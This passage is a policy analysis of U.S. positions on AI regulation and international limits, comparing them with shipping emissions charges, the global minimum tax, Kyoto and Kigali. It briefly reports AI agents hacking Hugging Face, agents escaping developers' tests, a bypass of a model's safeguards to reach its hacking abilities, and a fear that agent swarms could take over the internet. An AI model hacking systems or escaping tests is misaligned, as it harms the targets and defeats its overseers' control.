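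By July, Washington and Beijing were planning an official dialogue on AI, the first under Trump. The Biden administration had held one in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators believed Washington wanted to talk because it feared that China, which had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, was gaining the upper hand. If they were right, fear of Chinese influence can encourage Washington to cooperate as well as to resist global rules.

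Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Trump lowered expectations for U.S.-China AI guardrails. He said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China wanted the same, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But at the summit Xi publicly called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

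The summit nevertheless produced two agreements on AI: a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American side, led on this point by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel. But it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

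Kratsios soon wrote on X that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that Kratsios also rejected any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control". He evidently thought the United States could talk to Beijing about AI dangers while refusing to give an international body authority over them.

Trump went a little further in November. Hours after his APEC speech, he met Xi in Shenzhen for the third time that year. He told NBC afterwards that they both thought it good "to have at least minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The report of an agreement relies on Trump's account of a private conversation, and he described no rule that either country would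 have to follow.

It was still a change from September, when he had wanted to leave AI as it was. The two leaders still disagreed more broadly. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's renewed call for human control. Three days before the meeting, Washington had announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips.

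### Does Washington reject limits, or the bodies that would set them?

American officials have been most consistent in opposing permanent international bodies with authority over AI, which Kratsios, Helberg and Trump have all rejected. They have been less consistent about other kinds of cooperation.

| Arrangement | Binding? | Permanent body? | Limits American AI development? | American position |
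|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | No | Yes | No | Voted against |
| Carolina Principles | No | No | No | Proposed |
| Dialogue and incident channel with China | No | No | No | Agreed |
| Verification of the biological weapons ban | The ban is; the system is undefined | Probably | No | Proposed |
| Allied export controls on technology | Yes, under each country's law | No | No | Demanded |
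| "Minimum guardrails" with China | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Favored by Trump |

The forum matters to Washington, which voted against a UN panel that had no power but agreed to discuss AI incidents with China, its main rival. It seems to prefer arrangements that it leads or negotiates directly. That preference would favor a deal with China that each government enforces at home over a new UN agency.

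But none of the arrangements Washington has accepted so far would limit American AI development, so its willingness to talk to Beijing is weak evidence that it would accept a compute cap negotiated in those talks. Many of the officials' objections are also to the limits themselves. Kratsios's warning about speculative risks and Trump's about stifling AI would apply to a treaty between two countries as much as to one among 190.

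Officials raised the innovation objection in almost every statement, along with new concerns about central control and Chinese influence. None of them argued that global AI rules would single out American companies or take money from them, two complaints made in the disputes with Europe.

This hostility is also partly specific to the Trump administration. In September 2024, ten months before the Action Plan, the Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. American negotiators had helped win flexibility over how it applies to private companies, and the United States has not ratified it. The treaty does not restrict how much computing power a developer can use, and no American administration has yet agreed to a rule that does.

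## Do Americans object to limits on AI, or only to limits set abroad?

The Trump administration has fought state AI laws with some of the same arguments it uses against the EU. State legislators answer to American voters, which suggests that the administration objects to more than foreign control. But it has also restricted American AI companies itself, so it does not oppose every limit.

### The campaign against state laws

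California passed a law in 2025 that makes developers of the largest AI models publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York followed with a similar one. Colorado had already passed a law against AI systems that discriminate in decisions such as hiring. None of these laws caps computing power or requires a license to train a model.

Republicans in Congress made the first attempt to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to one to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because some senators who had supported the ban, including Ted Cruz of Texas, abandoned it only after a compromise collapsed.

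Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he wrote that companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win a race with America's adversaries. These are the innovation and rivalry objections, aimed at American lawmakers. He also complained that fifty sets of rules would burden start-ups, and that Colorado's law might force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal results for protected groups. His last complaint, that some states regulate beyond their borders, is close to the American complaint about the reach of the AI Act.

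Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous laws and deny some federal broadband money to the states that passed them. Losing the money would put pressure on a state much as a tariff does on a foreign government.

In the order, Trump asked his advisers to draft a law overriding state AI rules, but told them not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, governments' own use of AI, or computing and data-center infrastructure. States would therefore keep some control over where companies build data centers, but not necessarily over the AI models that companies train there.

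The advisers' recommendations came out on 20 March 2026. DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026) describes a four-page document with 27 recommendations, which Kratsios prepared with David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then Trump's special adviser on AI. They wanted Congress to rely on existing agencies for oversight and to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" (quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*, 2026). These included laws regulating AI development, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* says the recommendations are not binding, and DWT's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) says they lack details on how to turn them into law.

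Some opponents of state AI laws object to the inconsistency between them. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal AI law could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it replaces the patchwork of state laws. The same reasoning would favor one international rule over a different law in every country. Kratsios, however, told governments in New Delhi that AI rules "must be local" a month before he asked Congress for a single national standard.

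Members of Congress have proposed overriding state laws in return for federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators went further in September, with a draft that would also override state laws but would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government stop the release of unsafe models. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators from both parties were involved and that the power to stop releases would come close to licensing.

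The fight over state laws shows that the administration objects to AI rules on innovation grounds even when Americans make them. It is weaker evidence that officials oppose every limit, because they began to impose some in 2026.

### A voluntary review, and then an order to stop

In spring 2026 the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials and business leaders. Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June he signed another version, which BGR calls scaled back but Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls nearly identical to the first.

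The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary review in three steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners.
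3. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early so they can repair their own systems.

Trump added a clause saying that nothing in this part of the order authorized mandatory licensing or government approval of new models. He justified the review entirely on security grounds, and he began the order by refusing to "stifle" innovation with burdensome regulation.

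Ten days later, on 12 June, his administration imposed a license requirement under a different law. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, its model for the general public. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

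An American company had warned officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick relied on a legal power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on a rule that lets the Commerce Department require a license when exports might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners. The department had also said for years that using software remotely was not an export.

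Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen evidence of only a narrow weakness, which had exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, but it objected to how the government had used that power.

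The restrictions lasted 18 days, and the government lifted them in stages. Digital Policy Alert records that it let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 on 26 June and ended the restrictions on 30 June. Lutnick lifted them after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, according to the German broadcaster DW. He said that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reports. OpenAI had meanwhile released its new model first to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

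Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that developers and their customers worry about how readily the government might intervene. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his legal powers. Lutnick's action had several of the faults that American officials find in the AI Act: it was vague, reached users around the world, and disrupted a product already in wide use. The AI Act, by contrast, tells companies in advance which models it covers.

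The episode shows that the US government will stop the release of an American model when it fears the model could help foreign hackers. But the administration already had a poor relationship with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had tried to label a security risk, so it might have treated another company more gently. The order also restricted who could use a model and did not limit the computing power used to train one.

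### An industry regulator and a "morally binding" promise

After complaints from Anthropic and OpenAI, officials looked for a more predictable system. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent body to check the safety of AI models. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the body would resemble FINRA, which the brokerage industry funds to regulate itself under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The plan was meant to reassure Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and to give AI companies more certainty.

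Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a similar proposal days earlier. In his version, independent experts would review models, the industry would pay, and government laboratories would help design tests for cyber and biological threats. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk all praised it. In late July, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, judged that the administration and the industry could soon agree on such a body.

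Trump administration officials drafted an order to create a new AI regulator, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that it went no further. Sacks, who still advised Trump informally, had argued that a strong new Chinese model resulted from America "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of AI models.

The voluntary review advanced mostly in secret. An official said in August that its rules were complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The day before, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from advocacy groups, had asked Trump to publish them.

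*Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (Boak, 2026) reports that on 14 September Trump dismissed calls for guardrails as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. The only guardrail AI needed, he wrote, was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things. Trump apparently accepted limits that he could impose and lift himself, but opposed rules that would apply whether or not he approved. Both an international agreement and an act of Congress would take away some of that discretion.

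*Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026) reports that Trump rejected "globalist" control of AI at the UN eight days later. He still secured a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI by the end of the month. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, keep models from hacking other systems, and accept independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Nobody announced a way to enforce it, and Trump still opposed federal legislation.

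Meta signed the American promise, although it had refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Google had objected to the code's provisions on outside testing, yet both companies accepted independent audits when Trump asked. Who was asking probably mattered to them, but so did the terms. The American promise doesn't cover copyright and carries no fines, whereas the code is a guide to complying with a law that covers copyright and imposes fines.

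### Limits on chips

Washington's longest-running restriction on the AI industry is on chip exports. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a license to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The Biden administration introduced the requirement to slow China's military use of AI, and Trump has kept it while changing which chips China can buy.

In April 2025 the Trump administration extended its export licensing requirement, a security measure, to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result. Trump relented that summer, and in December he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 in return for the US government receiving 25% of the revenue.

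The US rule closest to a compute cap was also an export rule. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited the total computing power companies could export to most countries. It exempted 18 close allies and put no limit on computing power inside the United States. The Trump administration declined to enforce it, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of friendly governments.

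Export controls therefore show that both parties will accept large costs to American companies for security. But they are poor evidence that either party would accept a cap at home, because they are meant to preserve an American lead that an equal cap might reduce.

### Who in Washington wants limits?

The administration has no single view on limiting AI. Bessent wanted a standing body to check models, Lutnick used export law against a model, and Sacks opposed government approval. Vice President JD Vance said in September that the government should regulate AI "smartly", but he distrusted the companies asking for regulation, whose requests felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He seemed to fear, as he had in Paris in 2025, that large companies would use regulation against smaller ones.

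Other Republicans distrust the companies for different reasons. Josh Hawley of Missouri proposed a licensing system in 2023 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. In September 2025 the two introduced a bill that would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to the Energy Department for testing before release, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the effort to remove the ban on state laws. Alston & Bird notes that her draft federal law differs from the White House recommendations on copyright and on developers' liability. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida said that an executive order could not override state legislation. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and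 the public supports it.

These Republicans show that opposition to AI regulation is not universal in their party, though most of them are also nationalists. Hawley, for example, wants American officials to test American models but might not let an international inspector do it.

Democrats mostly support binding rules at home. In October 2026 Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan for mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents the plan as a response to catastrophic risks as well as other harms. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on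 new data centers. That would restrict computing power more directly than any testing law, though he was as concerned about jobs and electricity prices as about runaway AI.

### What have AI companies asked for?

OpenAI once proposed much of what American officials now reject. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. Later that month he and two colleagues suggested an international authority for superintelligence, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new authority would inspect and audit projects above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could restrict how companies released their systems. They also raised the idea of an agreed limit on how much the most advanced AI could improve each year.

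Two years later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous" for American leadership. By September 2026 he had moved back towards his earlier position. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face that July, he wrote that competitive pressure did not justify recklessness and that OpenAI would need the government's help with "international coordination", Boak reports. He did not say in that statement whether he still wanted an authority with inspectors.

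Anthropic has supported limits more consistently. It backed California's law in 2025. In June 2026, according to a headline in American Bazaar, it urged Washington not to block state rules before federal standards existed. That September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, partly because AI was becoming able to build its own successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet.

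AI developers have their own reasons to favor limits. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to rivals, so one worried about safety would prefer a rule that binds everyone. A licensing system could also protect the largest labs from new competitors, as Vance suspects. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it sells the chips that a compute cap would restrict, and it has lobbied against export controls.

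Parts of the industry are also paying to prevent regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive asked for international coordination in the same year that its president funded opponents of strict domestic rules.

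### What do polls show?

Most Americans tell pollsters they want more regulation of AI. Surveys by the Pew Research Center, Gallup and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, found large majorities in favor of caution. An older University of Maryland survey is especially useful because it asked about an international agency.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result | Cost named? | International body named? |
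|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 (published April 2025) | 5,410 adults | Will the government regulate AI too little or too much? | 58% worried more about too little, 21% about too much | No | No |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 adults | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% for rules, 9% for speed | Yes, slower development | No |
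| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | When should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% said not until it is proven safe, or never | No | No |
| University of Maryland, early 2024 | More than 3,000 registered voters | Should the United States seek an international agency to set standards for large AI projects and inspect them? | About three quarters in favor | Through opposing arguments | Yes |

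The Gallup result is the strongest evidence that Americans support limits on AI, because respondents chose rules even if they slowed AI development. But slower development is an abstract drawback to most people. Gallup did not ask whether they would accept lower growth or a smaller lead over China, the drawback Trump stresses.

The Maryland survey is the best test of whether Americans object more to limits on AI when an international body sets them. Respondents read arguments for and against each proposal, and they supported the international agency about as much as a new federal one. Most Republicans favored both. Voters therefore do not seem to share their government's hostility to international bodies, at least before politicians have campaigned on the subject. A treaty that Trump had attacked for months as globalist would probably poll worse among Republicans.

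All four surveys took place before AI agents escaped from their developers' tests in summer 2026. Boak reports that by September many voters also opposed new data centers and worried about jobs and education, which had made AI a political problem for Trump before the midterm elections. That discontent may help to pass domestic rules, but voters angry about a local data center do not necessarily want a treaty.

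### Would opposition outlast Trump?

A Democratic president would probably drop much of the current opposition to safety rules. In 2023 Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Cantwell's plan would go well beyond reporting. A Republican successor's position is harder to predict, because the party includes Hawley, who wants mandatory testing, and Vance, who distrusts the companies that ask for it.

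The disputes with Europe would fade less, because both parties have defended American companies against digital taxes, and Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, complained in 2021 that the EU's planned platform laws would fall disproportionately on those companies. An international AI rule that applied equally to Chinese and European developers would avoid most of that complaint.

Concern about China is likely to last longest, because leaders in both parties share it. Biden created the chip controls to hold China back, and members of both parties have pressed Trump to tighten them. So even a president who wanted to license AI models at home could refuse an international cap on computing power unless there was proof that China was obeying it. Biden, who was far more willing than Trump to regulate AI, asked American companies to report their largest training runs but never asked them to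 limit those runs.

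## How has the United States treated international limits in other fields?

The United States has usually refused binding international limits in other industries. In 1997 the Senate voted against the terms of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases before negotiators had finished it. The second Trump administration won an exemption from the main parts of a global minimum tax and has so far blocked a charge on emissions from shipping. But in 2022 the Senate approved an amendment that steadily cuts production of certain refrigerants. All four rules came out of talks that included the United States, so they resemble a global AI agreement more than the EU's laws do.

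### How the shipping charge would work

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency with 176 members, writes the safety and pollution rules for international shipping. In April 2025 its members approved the Net-Zero Framework, which would make the IMO the first global regulator to charge a whole industry for its greenhouse gas emissions. The charge would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, whatever flag they fly, according to the IMO.

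The framework measures how much greenhouse gas a fuel releases for each unit of energy, from extraction to burning. The current average is 93.3 grams per megajoule. The framework would set two limits for each year, both falling over time. A ship above the stricter limit would pay a fee on the excess, with a higher rate for any part above the looser limit. The money would go to an IMO-run fund that would reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries with the costs.

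For 2028, the approved text set limits 4% and 17% below a baseline of 93.3 grams. Ships would pay $380 a tonne for emissions above the looser limit and $100 a tonne for emissions between the two limits. A ship that burned 10,000 tonnes of average fuel, which supplies about 400 million megajoules, would owe about $570,000 at the higher rate and $485,000 at the lower, or just over $1 million in all. The fuel would cost about $8.4 million at November 2026 prices, so the fees would add roughly an eighth to that cost.

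The relevant pollution treaty has 108 parties, including the United States, and adoption requires two-thirds of the votes they cast. The change then takes effect without ratification unless a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's shipping tonnage, object within a set period of at least ten months. A government that formally objects is not bound, but other countries could still apply the rule to its ships in their ports. Foreign ships also carry nearly all of America's overseas trade, so an American objection would not spare American importers the cost.

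### The American case against it

In their August 2025 *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, Rubio, Lutnick and two other cabinet secretaries called the framework a tax on Americans levied by an "unaccountable UN organization". They also complained that it would exclude liquefied natural gas and biofuels, in which American companies are strong, and would "conveniently benefit China" by requiring expensive fuels that are not available worldwide. These are versions of the revenue, jurisdiction and rivalry objections that Washington makes to foreign rules, although this rule would also cover Chinese ships.

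The IMO says the charge is not a tax, partly because the money would go to a dedicated fund rather than to national treasuries. That is unlikely to reassure Washington. Zaritsky and Patrick (2026), in *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*, argue that the United States objects less to taxing shipping than to taxes that its own Treasury neither collects nor spends. They estimate that the charge would cost about $15 per American a year by 2030, or roughly $5 billion nationwide. Few American shipowners or fuel producers would earn the scheme's rewards.

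Trump has claimed the plan would raise shipping costs by 10% to 20% or more. That looks too high for the first years, since the fees would add about an eighth to the cost of average fuel, and fuel is only part of the cost of a voyage. But the fees would grow as the limits tightened, and cleaner fuels also cost more.

### Tariffs, port fees and the vote to adjourn

American diplomats walked out of the talks in April 2025 and threatened "reciprocal measures" against supporters, but countries approved the draft 63 to 16. A State Department spokesperson later said the government was preparing tariffs, visa restrictions and port levies in case the plan passed, according to Reuters' *U.S. Threatens Nations with Tariffs Over Support for IMO Net-Zero Shipping Deal* (2025). The Dutch government confirmed that American representatives had warned it directly. In October, Rubio and Transportation Secretary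 Sean Duffy also threatened sanctions on individual foreign officials, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework at the UN*.

Trump joined in the day before the decision, writing that the United States would not adhere to the plan "in any way, shape, or form", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump says US won't comply with proposed carbon tax on shipping industry*.

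On 17 October IMO members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn for a year (Schuler 2025, *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*). Singapore had proposed the delay and Saudi Arabia called the vote. China, which had supported the framework in April, voted to postpone it. Greece and Cyprus abstained, although the EU supported adoption.

The threats probably changed some votes. *Trump sinks global shipping climate tax* (Schonhardt, Mathiesen and Sapio, 2025) quotes Vanuatu's climate minister, Ralph Regenvanu, complaining of "relentless pressure" from Washington. But some governments had their own reasons. An official from Greece, which is home to some of the world's largest shipping companies, told the same reporters that there was not enough of the fuels the framework relied on. It is also unclear whether the framework would have passed, because 127 countries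 took part in the vote, while only the 108 parties to the pollution treaty could have voted on adoption.

Businesses were also divided. The US Chamber of Commerce applauded Trump, but the International Chamber of Shipping, whose members own more than 80% of the world's merchant fleet, was disappointed because shipowners wanted one global rule instead of many regional ones.

### What happened when the plan came back in 2026

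The administration used the extra year to try to end the plan. In April 2026 E&E News reported on a draft State Department cable that called for the IMO to stop considering the framework before it discussed anything else. American diplomats did not achieve this, but they and allies such as Saudi Arabia, Liberia and Panama won a hearing for alternatives. A State Department statement, *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax* (Pigott, 2026), claimed a "total collapse in support" for the original. That claim was premature, because the framework emerged largely intact from further talks in early September, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026).

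In November Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, listed four conditions for a plan that Washington could accept. Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026) reports them:

- The plan must be commercially realistic and count existing fuels, including liquefied natural gas and all biofuels.
- There should be a single emissions target, with a review by 2035.
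- Compliance must be voluntary, with no mandatory payments.
- The IMO must not run a fund that collects and redistributes money.

The third condition would leave the rule barely binding. The first would help American exporters, since the United States sells more liquefied natural gas than any other country. Zaritsky and Patrick estimate that counting the gas towards compliance could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year in sales if DiBella's own forecast of demand is right. DiBella also put the framework's worldwide cost at $53 billion to $265 billion a year, far above the $10 billion to $15 billion that ships would pay into the fund. More expensive fuel could explain part of the difference.

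Shortly before the next decision, DiBella warned countries with large shipping registries that supporting the original plan could cost them "billions of dollars". MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026) reports that she described the warning to the Financial Times and that the threats included sanctions on ships and cargo.

IMO members ended their meeting on 4 December without a vote on adoption, agreeing only on a three-page outline for further talks (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027*, 2026). The outline begins with one emissions limit and splits it into two at an unspecified later date. Instead of paying the fund, shipping companies could also invest in clean projects and keep the returns (Carbon Brief, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*,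 2026). The rules could now start in 2029 at the earliest, with the first compliance period in 2030, and the talks next April will concern the new text, not the original (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026).

Washington has therefore delayed the rule by about two years and moved the text towards its own position, but a majority that includes the EU, China and Brazil still supports the original framework, according to Carbon Brief. Most countries also favored keeping the fund, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). As with digital services taxes, American threats worked better against a rule not yet in force than they usually do against an established one.

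### The global minimum tax

In 2021 most of the world's governments agreed on a plan, negotiated through the OECD, to make large multinationals pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country where they operate. It covers groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million. If a group pays less than 15% somewhere, governments can collect the difference in this order:

1. The country where the group made the profit can collect it.
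2. If that country does not, the parent company's home country can.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it.

Suppose an American company makes $100 million in a country that taxes it at 9%. The top-up is $6 million, before some deductions for local staff and equipment. If neither that country nor the United States collected it, countries such as France or Japan could. The third step could also apply to profits made in the United States when American tax credits lowered a company's rate there below 15%.

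The plan was not a treaty, and no country had to adopt it. But if a country stayed out, others could tax its companies, which was meant to encourage it to join. The Biden administration helped negotiate the plan but could not get Congress to change American tax law to match. In July 2022 Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from West Virginia whose vote Biden needed, refused to support the change because he doubted other countries would follow and feared American companies would be left at a disadvantage.

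Trump withdrew American support for the OECD global tax deal on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He declared in a memorandum that the deal had no force in the United States unless Congress adopted it, and that it let foreign governments claim jurisdiction over American income. He also told the Treasury to prepare measures against countries whose taxes claimed such jurisdiction over American companies.

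Congress made a stronger threat with Section 899, the proposed tax increase on foreign investors. One of its triggers was the third step of the minimum tax. The threat was more credible than a tariff announced on social media because the increase would have applied to a listed country's companies and residents without a new investigation each time. But it also alarmed Wall Street, which feared that foreigners would buy fewer American assets.

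On 26 June 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding with the other G7 countries and asked Congress to drop Section 899. The G7 published the terms two days later. American groups would be exempt from the second and third steps, on both their American and foreign profits, because the United States already had its own minimum taxes. The wider group of countries agreed to this in January 2026 and plans to review the results by 2029. The first step still applies to American companies, so a low-taxed subsidiary in Ireland can still owe an Irish top-up tax.

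This was Washington's clearest success in the disputes since 2025. It won an exemption without enacting the new tax on investors. But the other governments kept the minimum tax for their own companies, and they can still tax the low-taxed profits American companies earn in their countries. They might have resisted harder if Trump had demanded that they abandon the whole plan.

### Kyoto and the Senate's 95–0 vote

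American resistance to international limits is much older than Trump's presidency. In 1997 governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions. They had agreed two years earlier to exempt developing countries such as China and India from new targets, on the grounds that industrialized countries had caused most of the problem and could better afford to act.

On 25 July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It stated that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that would require cuts by industrialized countries without also requiring specific commitments from developing ones in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, but President Bill Clinton could not ignore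 it because a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting.

Senators voted unanimously for the resolution, but for different reasons. John Kerry, a Democrat who wanted strong action on climate change, supported it because he thought developing countries should take part, though not on the same terms as developed ones. Other senators wanted no treaty at all. Companies and trade groups from the coal, oil, car and other industries had begun a $13 million advertising campaign with the slogan that the treaty was not global and would not work.

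Negotiators finished the protocol that December without targets for developing countries. It required the United States to cut its average annual emissions over 2008 to 2012 to 7% below the 1990 level. Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001, citing its exemption for China and India and the likely harm to the American economy, the same two objections as in the resolution. The protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States.

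The United States could stay out of the Kyoto Protocol without the treaty putting any charge on American goods or companies, so it did not threaten anyone over it. Shipping fees and top-up taxes would have reached Americans even if the United States stayed out, which helps explain why the Trump administration resorted to threats.

### Why the Senate accepted the Kigali Amendment

The clearest case of the United States accepting international limits involves hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Manufacturers adopted them to replace chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but many HFCs warm the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to reduce them under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer.

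The Kigali Amendment sets declining limits on each country's production and consumption of HFCs, with consumption calculated as production plus imports minus exports. Each gas is weighted by its warming effect, so one tonne of HFC-134a, once the standard refrigerant in car air conditioners, uses 1,430 tonnes of a country's allowance, measured in CO2 equivalent. Most rich countries, including the United States, must cut their totals by 85% by 2036. China had to freeze its total from 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045, while India and some others have until 2047 to make an 85% cut. Members must also license HFC imports and exports and, from 2033, ban HFC trade with countries outside the agreement.

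American companies wanted the United States to ratify the Kigali Amendment. Honeywell and Chemours had developed replacement refrigerants and stood to sell more of them, and equipment makers preferred one timetable to a mixture of state rules. An industry study predicted that ratification would create 33,000 manufacturing jobs in the United States by 2027. The US Chamber of Commerce, which later opposed the shipping charge, also supported ratification.

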